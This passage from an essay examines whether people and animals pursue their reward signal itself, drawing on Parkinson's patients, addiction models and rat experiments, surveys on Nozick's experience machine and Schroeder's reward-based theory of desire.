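When levodopa wears off, patients become stiff and slow, and many also feel anxious, depressed or afraid. According to *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, patients with the syndrome say they take extra doses to avoid these feelings. People with addictions often justify their drug use, so this explanation may be partly an excuse. But other evidence supports it. Zhang and colleagues report that in these patients the psychological effects of wearing off often come before visible physical changes. The syndrome can also begin after patients stop taking another dopamine drug and feel ill as a result.

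Zhang and colleagues also collected reports on 17 patients with the syndrome who received deep brain stimulation, a Parkinson's treatment that can ease "off" symptoms. The overuse stopped or greatly improved in 12 of them, as expected if they had been taking the drug for relief. It stayed the same or got worse in the other five. The operation also lets doctors reduce the dose, which might itself weaken the compulsion, so the 12 improvements don't prove that those patients had been taking the drug for relief.

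Relief could explain much of the behaviour in the electrode cases too. Synofzik's patient was anxious, Denys's patient had finally begun to feel well, and the man with narcolepsy needed to stay awake. Pain relief is a less likely motive for Portenoy's patient, at least later on, because according to chemicalmind, the electrode stopped controlling her pain after a few months but she used it more.

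Someone who presses a button to end a bad feeling is still changing their brain directly instead of dealing with its cause, so a person seeking relief may still want an internal state. But these cases are a poor guide to what healthy people would do, because someone who already feels well has less to gain.

Dopamine drugs also lead many Parkinson's patients to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada in which 13.6% had at least one such disorder, about three times the 4% rate of compulsive drug use in the British and Italian clinics. Part of this gap is due to differences between the drugs. Gambling and similar problems are most common with drugs that imitate dopamine, whereas overuse is more closely associated with levodopa. Among patients who took levodopa alone, 7.2% had one of these disorders, still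 somewhat more than 4%, although the studies counted cases differently. Raising dopamine seems to make patients pursue rewards in the outside world at least as often as it makes them pursue more of the drug.

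## Are people with addictions pursuing their reward signal?

Few people have had an electrode in their reward circuits, but hundreds of millions take drugs that act on the same circuits. Cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing the dopamine they release. Nicotine excites dopamine neurons directly. Heroin and other opioids suppress the cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, and alcohol raises dopamine in several ways. Food raises dopamine because the brain detects it and registers it as good, whereas a drug can raise dopamine when nothing good has happened. After an injection of an addictive drug, mice work less for laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons, which suggests that the drug and the laser have much the same effect.

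The speed of the rise in dopamine matters as well as its size. *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases* reports that people who smoke or inject drugs tend to become addicted more often and more severely than people who swallow or snort them. Smoking and injecting deliver drugs faster, and they are more rewarding even when the drug reaches the same level in the blood.

Opioids also have effects that don't depend on dopamine. Rats keep injecting themselves with heroin after experimenters deplete the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens. In people taking methadone for heroin addiction, an injection of heroin caused a marked high without raising dopamine in the striatum. Someone who craves heroin may therefore want an effect that dopamine doesn't produce.

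### An error that learning cannot cancel

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the prediction error δ shrinks as the learner comes to expect the reward. The neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that drugs break this rule. In his model, a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel. Slightly simplified, the error becomes

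δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The second term inside the brackets keeps the error from falling below D, however much reward the learner already expects. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, γ is 1 and nothing of value follows the reward. A natural reward has r = 1 and D = 0, and a drug has r = 1 and D = 1. The table shows the value the learner gives to the situation before each reward.

| Times received | Value before the natural reward | Value before the drug |
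|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.34 |

The value of the natural reward settles at 1. Every dose of the drug adds at least 0.1 to its value, so after a hundred doses its value is at least 10. Redish's own simulations used a D of only 0.025, so the drug began as an ordinary reward and slowly became compelling.

The learner in this model pursues the drug, not dopamine, and the dopamine surge explains why it values the drug too highly. If Redish is right, addiction is a dramatic case of claim 1, that the signal reinforces whatever precedes it, but it does not support the idea that people want the signal.

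Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, because the brain adapts to cocaine. He got similar results when he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, which kept all the values finite. In the model, the learner can still choose another reward over the drug if that reward is large enough, but it has to be larger the more experience the learner has with the drug. Redish therefore predicted that higher prices would deter heavy users less than new ones, and that paying people to abstain would work best early in an addiction.

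His most distinctive prediction was that cocaine would not produce Kamin's blocking effect, in which rats learn little about a new cue because they already expect the reward and so have no prediction error. Cocaine should always cause an error, so rats should learn about the new cue even when they expect the drug.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007. They taught rats that one cue accompanied cocaine, then presented a second cue along with the first. These rats learned less about the second cue than rats without the earlier training, as also happens with food. In 2010 Katherine Marks, David Kearns and colleagues trained rats to press two levers that each delivered a large dose of cocaine, then reduced the dose from one of them. According to the model, even the smaller dose should have kept adding value to its lever. Instead, the rats came to prefer the lever that still delivered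 the large dose.

Yet Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking with a one-second burst of laser stimulation. Cocaine may raise dopamine too slowly to reproduce such a burst. Cocaine may also act as a large primary reward r, which a learner can come to expect. That would explain both results that contradict Redish.

### Sensitization, habit or choice

In a later chapter, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) notes that addiction remains hard to define. Early accounts treated it as a lack of will and later ones as a disease. Three other explanations now compete with his model, and they differ on what the person is pursuing.

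In Robinson and Berridge's theory of incentive sensitization, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a pipe or a street corner. These cues trigger more and more "wanting", while "liking" for the drug stays the same or declines. Brain scans partly support the theory. In people with addictions, drug cues release dopamine in the upper part of the striatum, but these people's overall dopamine response is weaker than normal.

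On the habit account, people start taking a drug because they want its effects, but after long use the situation alone triggers the behaviour. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a devaluation test with 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of drug abuse. They learned which responses earned points towards money, and the researchers then made some of the points worthless. The cocaine users were more likely to keep making the responses that no longer paid. This shows that they form habits easily, which may have been true before they ever took cocaine, but the task involved points rather than drugs.

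Getting an illegal drug usually takes planning, which habit explains poorly. In 2018 Bryan Singer, Terry Robinson and colleagues made rats solve a different puzzle each day to obtain cocaine, so that no fixed sequence of movements would work for long. The rats still developed signs of addiction, such as working harder for the drug over time. Habits may contribute to addiction, but these rats became strongly motivated to take cocaine without relying on a habit.

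The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that people with addictions choose drugs voluntarily, but weigh each occasion separately and ignore how the occasions add up. For example, suppose that for someone who has been sober for a while, a day on the drug is worth 8 and a sober day 6. After months of use, a day on the drug is worth only 4 and a sober day 2. The drug is the better choice on any single day, but someone who always chooses it ends up with 4 a day instead of the 6 they would get by staying sober.

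Heyman explains addiction without a special signal. He argues that drug users want what everyone wants but misjudge how much of it their choices bring overall. If he is right, better alternatives or a clearer view of the total should lead people to stop, whereas a fixed habit should respond much less to either.

### Pressing on through shocks

A drug affects the whole brain, so researchers have also looked for compulsion in mice that stimulate only their dopamine neurons. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) describes an experiment by Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva. Their mice pressed a lever three times for each burst of laser stimulation. Once they had learned this, every third burst came with an electric shock to the feet.

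Somewhat more than half of the 109 mice kept stimulating themselves once the shocks began, and the others largely gave up. When the researchers repeated the test over two months, the same mice tended to persist (correlation 0.88). Yet before the shocks, both groups had stimulated themselves at about the same rate and had been willing to press about the same number of times for a single burst. The persistent mice did not have more light-sensitive neurons either.

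Redish's model does not easily explain this, because it implies that mice that receive the same surges equally often should value the lever equally. The persistent mice had a stronger connection to the striatum from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that helps animals weigh up outcomes. When the researchers strengthened this connection in mice that had given up, those mice became persistent, and weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect. The mice were genetically identical, and the researchers do not know why the connection strengthened in only some of them.

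The role of the orbitofrontal cortex suggests that the persistent mice wanted the stimulation and gave too little weight to the shock. That would fit claim 2, that the animal works for the signal as an outcome it represents. But a mouse pressing from habit would also ignore the shocks, and the researchers did not test for habit by devaluing the stimulation.

The same split into persistent and sensitive groups appeared later in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, in which mice poked their noses into a hole for stimulation. At the Geneva laboratory, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, gave mice cocaine instead of laser stimulation, and again only some persisted. About 20% of rats with a long history of cocaine use keep taking it despite shocks. Direct stimulation of dopamine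 neurons therefore seems to produce compulsion in a larger share of animals than cocaine does, but many animals still stop stimulating themselves when they get shocked for it.

### Cocaine or something sweet

The mice in these experiments had nothing else to work for. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*. One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then chose between them eight times. They had plenty of food and water in their home cages, so they were neither hungry nor thirsty.

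Saccharin was preferred by 94% of the rats. Raising the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, did not change this, and neither did requiring more presses for both rewards. The researchers also let 11 rats take cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days. Their daily intake more than tripled, but none preferred cocaine when they could choose. Ten other rats took cocaine for an hour just before the test, then switched abruptly to saccharin.

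Lenoir and colleagues compared earlier measurements of dopamine in the lower striatum and found that cocaine raised it far more than sweet water did. If rats pursued the largest rise in dopamine, they should have chosen cocaine, but they chose saccharin. Redish's theory also has trouble explaining this choice, since it predicts that several hundred doses would make cocaine hard to resist. Incentive sensitization has trouble too, because the rats chose saccharin even as they became more sensitive to cocaine's stimulant effects.

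Timing may explain part of the preference for saccharin. Saccharin reached the rat's tongue in under two seconds, whereas cocaine took about six seconds to have a visible effect. Animals typically discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so a reward of size A after a delay d is worth A/(1 + kd), where k measures the animal's impatience. Suppose k is 1 per second, saccharin has size 1 and arrives after one second, and cocaine has size 2 and arrives after six. Saccharin is then worth 1/2, or 0.50, to the rat, and cocaine 2/7, or 0.29. If both arrive 20 seconds later, saccharin is worth 1/22, or 0.05, and cocaine 2/27, or 0.07, so the rat should switch to cocaine.

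The same laboratory later ran this test, and rats did shift to cocaine as the delay to both rewards grew. Cocaine may therefore be the larger reward, and rats may choose saccharin because it acts sooner. However, Lenoir and colleagues had already delayed the saccharin alone by up to 18 seconds, and their rats still preferred the saccharin. The two results are compatible only if cocaine's full effect comes well after its first visible sign.

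### Cocaine or company

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug infusion and opening a door to spend time with another rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after taking methamphetamine for many days. The preference held for both sexes, at different doses, and in rats that met several criteria for addiction. It weakened when the researchers delayed the social contact or made the rats endure a shock to get it.

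The choice also affected later craving. When the researchers took methamphetamine away from some rats, those rats pressed for it more after 15 days without it than after one. Rats that had given it up in favour of company showed no such increase.

Rats made the opposite choice when the drug was alcohol. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022), 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. In another experiment, housing some rats alone for weeks made them work harder for company but did not make them choose it over alcohol. Rats kept choosing alcohol even when it required at least ten times as many presses as company. Yet the same laboratory had found that only about 15% of rats choose alcohol over saccharin. So Venniro's experiments don't show that company generally protects against drugs, and no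 single pair of rewards can show that rats prefer natural rewards to chemical ones.

None of these experiments tests claim 3, the preference for a reward signal without its source, because saccharin and the company of other rats also cause reward signals. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that when rats could reactivate the neurons that had responded to company, they did. A rat that opens the door to another rat may therefore be choosing the better signal. But the experiments do show that animals don't always choose a drug, even though it acts directly on the dopamine system.

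### Who becomes addicted, and who stops

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent, but most people who use nicotine do. Two 2011 analyses by Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a survey of about 43,000 US adults to estimate how many users of each drug ever become dependent, and how many of those later stop being dependent.

| Drug | Users who become dependent | Time until half are no longer dependent | Share who eventually stop being dependent |
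|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 68% | 26 years | 84% |
| Alcohol | 23% | 14 years | 91% |
| Cocaine | 21% | 5 years | 99% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 6 years | 97% |

These figures overstate the chances of recovery. The survey covered households, so it missed people who were in prison, sleeping rough or dead. The last column is a projection, and some of the people it counts will have relapsed later. Even so, the size of the dopamine signal alone can't easily explain the ranking. Cocaine acts on dopamine more directly than nicotine does, yet people stop being dependent on it much sooner. The difference is easier to understand in terms of the drawbacks of using each drug and the alternatives to it, since cigarettes are legal, cheap and compatible with a job.

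Heroin was cheap and pure in Vietnam during the war, and about one in five of the American enlisted men whom the sociologist Lee Robins studied became addicted to narcotics there. Robins followed them after they came home in 1971. Only about 5% of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months, and about 12% within three years. Around half of them used heroin again, but most of those men did not become addicted again.

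If a drug permanently raised its own value in the brain, many more of these men should have relapsed after taking it again. But heroin was more expensive at home, and the men had left behind both the war and the places they associated with the drug. The results therefore fit both Heyman's explanation, that the men now had better options, and the explanation that they no longer met the cues that triggered their "wanting".

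Paying people to abstain changes the alternatives more directly. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported on 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence. Over 12 weeks, half could earn vouchers for goods, worth up to about $1,000 in total, by giving cocaine-free urine samples. The voucher group averaged about 12 consecutive weeks off cocaine, compared with six for patients who had the same counselling without vouchers. Since modest payments can reduce drug use, the behaviour can't be wholly automatic. But the vouchers did not work for everyone. Redish thinks his model predicts this partial success, because the drug's value is too high in some users for the vouchers to exceed it. *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* would attribute the failures to rewards that were too small or too brief. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining payments with rewards that matter to each patient,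 such as social ones, but this is still a hypothesis.

### The drug, the feeling, relief or the signal

A person who wants cocaine might want the drug itself, the way it feels, relief from feeling bad, or the activity of their reward system. These usually occur together, but some experiments separate them.

In 2010, Jed Rose and colleagues let smokers choose between puffs of smoke with almost no nicotine and nicotine delivered into a vein. The smokers chose the smoke more often, preferring its taste, smell and feel to a drug that acts directly on dopamine neurons. This is one of the closest things to a test of claim 3 in people, and the result counts against the claim. It isn't decisive, because after years of smoking the smoke itself had probably become a cue that triggers a reward signal, and the experiment didn't block that signal.

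People care how a drug feels, but they don't always need to feel it to choose it. In the experiment Berridge cites, cocaine users chose doses too low to feel. Heroin users can have a strong high without a rise in dopamine. Someone who wants the high would therefore sometimes choose a different drug from someone who wants dopamine.

Relief is clearly part of the motive for taking opioids. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* reports that monkeys dependent on opioids choose them more often during withdrawal, and that morphine reverses the increase. Many Parkinson's patients also give relief as their reason for taking too much levodopa. However, when Venniro's group forced rats to abstain from methamphetamine, the rats sought it more after 15 and 45 days than after one. Relief from withdrawal cannot explain this, because withdrawal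 should have been at its worst after one day.

The best evidence that animals want something like the signal comes from substitute drugs. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* also reviews experiments in which animals chose between cocaine and food. Drugs that mainly release dopamine, such as d-amphetamine, reduced the animals' choice of cocaine, but drugs that release serotonin, with or without dopamine, did not. The animals may have wanted cocaine for its effect on dopamine, which drugs like d-amphetamine already provided. But d-amphetamine might also have made each dose of cocaine less effective, and then even a learner that relied only on stored values would have chosen cocaine less.

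None of this supports claim 4, that the learner wants the signal under the description "my reward". People used opium and alcohol for thousands of years before anyone had heard of dopamine, and a drug user who reads about dopamine does not usually start looking for other ways to raise it. People's greater focus on the rush also counts against the claim, because someone who wanted as much dopamine as possible should be satisfied with a slow rise of the same total size.

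### Wanting not to want

Many people with addictions want to stop. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used addiction as an example to distinguish desires for things from desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. When it does, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. His willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it. Portenoy's patient, who begged others to keep the stimulator from her and then demanded it back, resembles the unwilling addict.

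Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and considered desire offers one explanation of how people can be drawn to a drug they think is bad for them. A cue triggers "wanting" through the dopamine system, whatever the person thinks of the drug, while a considered desire depends on what the person believes would be good. On this account, the reward system makes the person strongly "want" the drug without changing their judgement of it, so they have two conflicting desires at once.

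The psychiatrist George Ainslie instead explains the conflict by hyperbolic discounting, which makes preferences change over time. Suppose that a drink this evening is worth 4, a clear head ten hours later is worth 10, and a drinker divides each value by one plus the delay in hours. A day before the drink, she values it at 4/25, or 0.16, and the clear head at 10/35, or 0.29, so she sincerely plans to stay sober. With the glass in front of her, she values the drink at 4 and the clear head at 10/11, or 0.9, so she drinks, and she sincerely regrets it the next day. This explanation doesn't need a separate system for "wanting", but it has difficulty accounting for people who say, even as they take the drug, that they don't want to.

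A drinker of this kind has a reason to restrict her later choices while she still prefers sobriety. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose deposits they would lose if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. A smoker who expected to keep wanting cigarettes and didn't mind would have no reason to sign up. About 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and a surprise test at 12 months showed a similar difference. The people who signed up had planned against a desire they expected to have.

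## Would people choose pleasant experience cut off from its usual causes?

The smokers who staked their savings on quitting already knew what they would be giving up. Philosophers have asked people whether they would, hypothetically, spend their lives having pleasant experiences of things that are not happening.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a customer's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would choose two years of experiences at a time, coming out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, she would believe it was all real. Others could plug in too, so she would not need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asked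 whether one should plug in for life, and expected his readers to refuse.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but Nozick thought there would be no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world made by people, but many want contact with something deeper. He then imagined a "transformation machine" that would make people into whoever they wished to be, and a "result machine" that would produce any effect on the world that they would have produced. He thought something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

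Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If hedonism about well-being is true, a life with more pleasure and less pain is better for the person living it, whatever causes those feelings.
2. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure and less pain than ordinary life.
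3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for the person living it.
4. Yet most reasonable people would refuse to plug in, even when they consider only their own good.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
6. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
7. So hedonism is probably false.

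The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the experience machine argument needs inferences to the best explanation, because the fact that most people value something doesn't prove that it is valuable.

Whether people want their own reward signals is a question about motives, so only steps 4 and 5 are relevant. These steps bear on a different doctrine, psychological hedonism, which Singh defines in *Is Pleasure all that Matters* as the view that only pleasure motivates people. If people want contact with reality for its own sake, psychological hedonism is false, even if that contact does them no good.

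### How people answer

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own version of the experience machine, 66 preferred reality. Philosophers answer in much the same way. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of the 1,642 who answered the question about the machine, 77% would not enter it, 13% would, and 10% gave some other answer. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wondered whether they should have asked what it is rational to do.

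In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. An official tells you that your whole life so far has taken place inside an experience machine. You were connected by mistake instead of someone else, according to his scenario as quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022). You can stay, with your memory of the conversation erased, or go back to your real life. De Brigard tested several versions, with about 24 students each. In one, the real you is in a maximum-security prison, and in another you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In a third, you learn only that your real life is nothing like the one you know.

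Weijers tried to keep people from favoring the life they already have. In his scenario a stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to decide which would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

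Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves their view of the world intact. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked American adults recruited online to consider an offer of a permanent place in a machine. Some of them also read that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own.

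| Scenario | Who answered | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 students | 16% |
| "Would you enter?" | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |
| Already plugged in, real life in prison | De Brigard's students | 87% |
| Already plugged in, real life rich in Monaco | De Brigard's students | 50% |
| Already plugged in, real life merely very different | De Brigard's students | 59% |
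| Boris, happier in the machine | 77 students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 adults online | 10% |
| Short version of Nozick's machine | Hindriks and Douven's participants | 29% |
| Pill instead of machine | Hindriks and Douven's participants | 53% |
| Permanent place in a machine | 140 adults online | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 adults online | 68% |

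People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, so no single figure shows how many would plug into an experience machine. Answers may also vary with the audience. The Niskanen Center's *choosing the experience machine* quotes the philosopher Megan Fritts, who reported in 2021 that all but one student in a class wanted to enter for life. That had never happened to her before.

### Habit, disbelief and duty

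De Brigard attributed the refusals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People who think they live in reality choose to stay there, and many who imagine they live in a machine choose to stay in it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

The bias is probably real, but it seems too small to explain most of the refusals. In an earlier version of the Boris study, 45 of 93 students (48%) favoured the machine when Boris had simply received an offer, and 75 of 124 (60%) did when he had already spent half his life inside. Removing the status quo shifted the answers by about 12 percentage points, while the gap between Nozick's scenario and the final Boris scenario is nearly 40. De Brigard's reversed cases also change more than the status quo. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine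 means losing everyone you know, and some people may stay for that reason.

Status quo bias is also a problem for psychological hedonism. A person who turns down a much more pleasant life because she prefers the one she has is not simply pursuing pleasure. The bias weakens the case that she wants reality, but it doesn't show that she wants pleasant feelings instead.

Some people refuse because they don't believe the machine would work. Of the students who rejected Nozick's offer, 34% gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Excluding them leaves 57 students, of whom about 44 (77%) refused. This calculation relies on students' stated reasons, and people don't always know why they chose as they did. In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, Rawlette (2010) argues that telling people to ignore a worry often fails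 to remove it, and that a scenario needs concrete details to dispel it. Professional training doesn't seem to help much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers who chose reality misread or embellished the scenario about as often as other people did.

Others refuse because of their duties. "I cannot ignore my husband and son," one of Löhr's philosophers wrote, although Nozick had tried to rule out such reasons. In Weijers's 2018 survey, support for plugging in rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends were already in machines. The rise may not be due to duty alone, since people who stayed out would also be lonelier without their family and friends.

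When people refuse the experience machine because of duties to others, their refusal is evidence against hedonism as a theory of motivation. A mother who refuses for her son's sake wants him to be looked after. The machine could give her the experience of looking after him, but she refuses because he would still be alone. Such refusals are irrelevant to arguments about well-being, because people can sacrifice their own good for others.

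Rowland's result is the clearest sign that reality itself matters to people. When Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 participants chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. When asked to explain their choice, only one of the 73 said it made no difference. This weakens the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection that the study is badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. A better objection is that Boris loses nothing by living in reality in this version. Someone who thought there was only a small chance that reality mattered would still choose it, so the 90% does not show that people value reality highly.

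Rowland suggests that many people value both reality and pleasure, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. This fits the table better than Nozick's view or hedonism. Almost everyone keeps reality when they lose no pleasure by doing so, about half give it up when the machine is much more enjoyable, and nearly all of De Brigard's students gave it up when their real life was in prison. Mood may matter too. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to favour the machine, although he tested many possible influences without correcting for the number of tests.

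### Why a machine for experiences is not a lever for reward

A customer of the experience machine who chooses to make a friend gets the sights, conversations and thoughts that go with it, and her brain presumably responds as it would to a real friend. The machine therefore simulates the source of the reward and lets the reward signal follow in the ordinary way, whereas wireheading triggers the signal directly, without even a simulated friend. Someone could enter the machine because she loves mountains and can no longer climb, without wanting her reward signal at all.

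*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) considers a case closer to wireheading. Inglis argues that Nozick's machine and its variants are poor tests of hedonism, because a customer could also use them to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. When Inglis offered people pure pleasure instead, most rejected it. This makes it harder to attribute the popularity of some experience machines to a desire for pleasure alone. Wireheading could still differ from Inglis's machine, because the dopamine signal that animals work for may bring little pleasure.

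The surveys also don't quite test claim 3, that a learner prefers the signal without the source to the source without the signal. Rowland's Boris can have either real friends or imaginary ones, and he would enjoy both equally. To test claim 3, his real life would have to contain friends and achievements that gave him no reward signal. Many people who refuse Nozick's machine might prefer it to such a life.

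One advantage of the surveys over experiments on rats is that people answer before the signal can train their preferences. But for the same reason, their answers are a poor guide to what they would do after a month in the machine. Addicts, self-stimulating animals and the patients who asked their doctors for more stimulation all chose after the drug or current had acted on them, whereas De Brigard's students only imagined having lived in a machine.

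Smith objected that people filling in a questionnaire can't share the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this detachment should make their judgement more rational. That is a reasonable defence if the question is which life is better, but it doesn't help to predict behaviour. A person can judge that the real life is better and still want the other one, just as many smokers think they should quit and still want to smoke. Weijers's and Rowland's questions about Boris are even less useful for predicting behaviour, since they ask what is best for a stranger.

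### Does pleasure depend on wanting something else?

Nozick remarked that people want some experiences only because they first want to do the things themselves. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had used a similar idea in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) against the claim that people do everything for their own pleasure. A hungry man enjoys eating bread but would not enjoy swallowing a stone. Butler explained that the man has an appetite for bread and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on his already having a desire for bread. That desire can't be for the pleasure of eating, because the pleasure wouldn't exist without it.

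If Butler is right, the machine's library would appeal only to people who already want things outside it. A customer who had never cared about friendship would get little from seeming to make a friend.

Psychological hedonists have two good answers to Butler. The first is that some pleasures need no earlier desire. A newborn baby likes sugar the first time it tastes it, and the rat's first pellet gives r = 1 before the rat has learned to want pellets. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson give the second answer in *Unto Others* (1998), where they argue that Butler overlooked a possible chain of causes. A man might want pleasure, come to want bread as a means to it, eat the bread and get the pleasure. The pleasure would then depend on his desire for bread, as Butler thought, but he would want the bread only for the sake of pleasure.

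Butler's argument therefore fails as a proof. The experience machine is a better test because it separates the means from the supposed end. If people wanted real friends only as a means to pleasure, they should stop wanting them when they learn that a machine would give them more pleasure without friends, much as a goal-directed rat stops pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants. In surveys, however, many people's answers suggest that they would still want real friends.

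Hedonists can reply that people refuse because the idea of the tank is unpleasant now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares those who refuse to people who avoid the dentist even though a visit would spare them pain later. This probably explains some refusals, but it doesn't explain why the idea is so unpleasant. The obvious explanation is that people care about the things they would lose.

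Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire for contact with reality, so a refusal to plug in is not evidence against hedonism. Desires may form this way, but what caused a desire is a separate question from what it is a desire for. A boy might come to care about his friends because their company was pleasant, yet as an adult care about what happens to them after he dies, when it can give him no pleasure. A hedonist who maintains that the man still really wants only pleasure has to assume an unconscious desire that his choices don't reveal.

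In 1989, Nozick added the example of a man who is happy only because others deceive him. Critics and friends pretend to admire his art, his partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him. The man takes pleasure in their admiration, faithfulness and love because he thinks they are real. But he wants them to be real, not just to have the pleasure of believing in them.

### Desire as what the brain treats as a reward

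Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) makes reward central to desire without making it the thing people want. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward, meaning that the brain uses its representation of the thing to help produce the reward signal.

Suppose a father wants his daughter to be safe. When he hears her come home, his brain represents that she is safe. This representation raises his reward signal, which strengthens whatever led up to it, perhaps the habit of offering her a lift. On Schroeder's theory, he desires her safety because that is what the representation is about. The reward signal makes this state a desire rather than a mere belief, but he doesn't have to want the signal or know it exists.

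The theory also explains why he might refuse the experience machine. Inside it, he would falsely believe that his daughter was safe, and this would raise his reward signal just as a true belief would. But his desire would be satisfied only if she really were safe. A person can therefore learn entirely through reward signals and still have good reason, given his own desires, to refuse a machine that would supply them.

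Schroeder's theory is compatible with claim 4, that a learner wants the signal as "my reward". A person would have this desire if the thought that their reward signal was high itself raised the signal. But it would be one desire among others, not the hidden goal of them all. An electrode wouldn't automatically create it, because current that triggers the signal directly, without any representation of an outcome, could strengthen lever-pressing without making the rat desire the current.

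One objection is that desire doesn't seem to require learning. Suppose a brain injury leaves a woman unable to learn from rewards, but she still asks for water when thirsty and hopes her children will visit. Most people would say she wants these things. Schroeder can answer that ordinary judgements about odd cases don't settle what desire is, just as they didn't settle what water is made of. The comparison works only if the reward system is the common cause of motivation and pleasure, as he believes. If motivation can continue without the reward system, the woman's behaviour is good evidence that she has desires.

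Critics can also argue that the theory reverses cause and effect. The father's brain seems to treat his daughter's safety as a reward because he already cares about her. Pober's example of Marge raises a related doubt. Marge loves frog legs once she tries them, so her brain was ready to reward her for eating them before she wanted them. Schroeder can reply that her brain was not yet using any representation of frog legs to produce reward, but then he has to explain which of a brain's many possible responses count as treating something as a reward.

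The most serious difficulty for Schroeder's theory is identifying the reward signal. Schultz's trained monkeys had a dopamine burst when the light came on but none when the expected juice arrived. If the burst were what made something desired, the monkeys would have wanted the light for its own sake and stopped wanting the juice. To avoid this conclusion, Schroeder needs the signal to be the primary reward r, which scores the juice itself, rather than the prediction error δ. But if r is only an abstraction over many separate systems, there may be no single fact about what a brain treats as a reward. Two of those systems could respond to different features of the same meal, such as its taste and the energy it provides, and the theory would then need another rule to determine which feature the animal wants.

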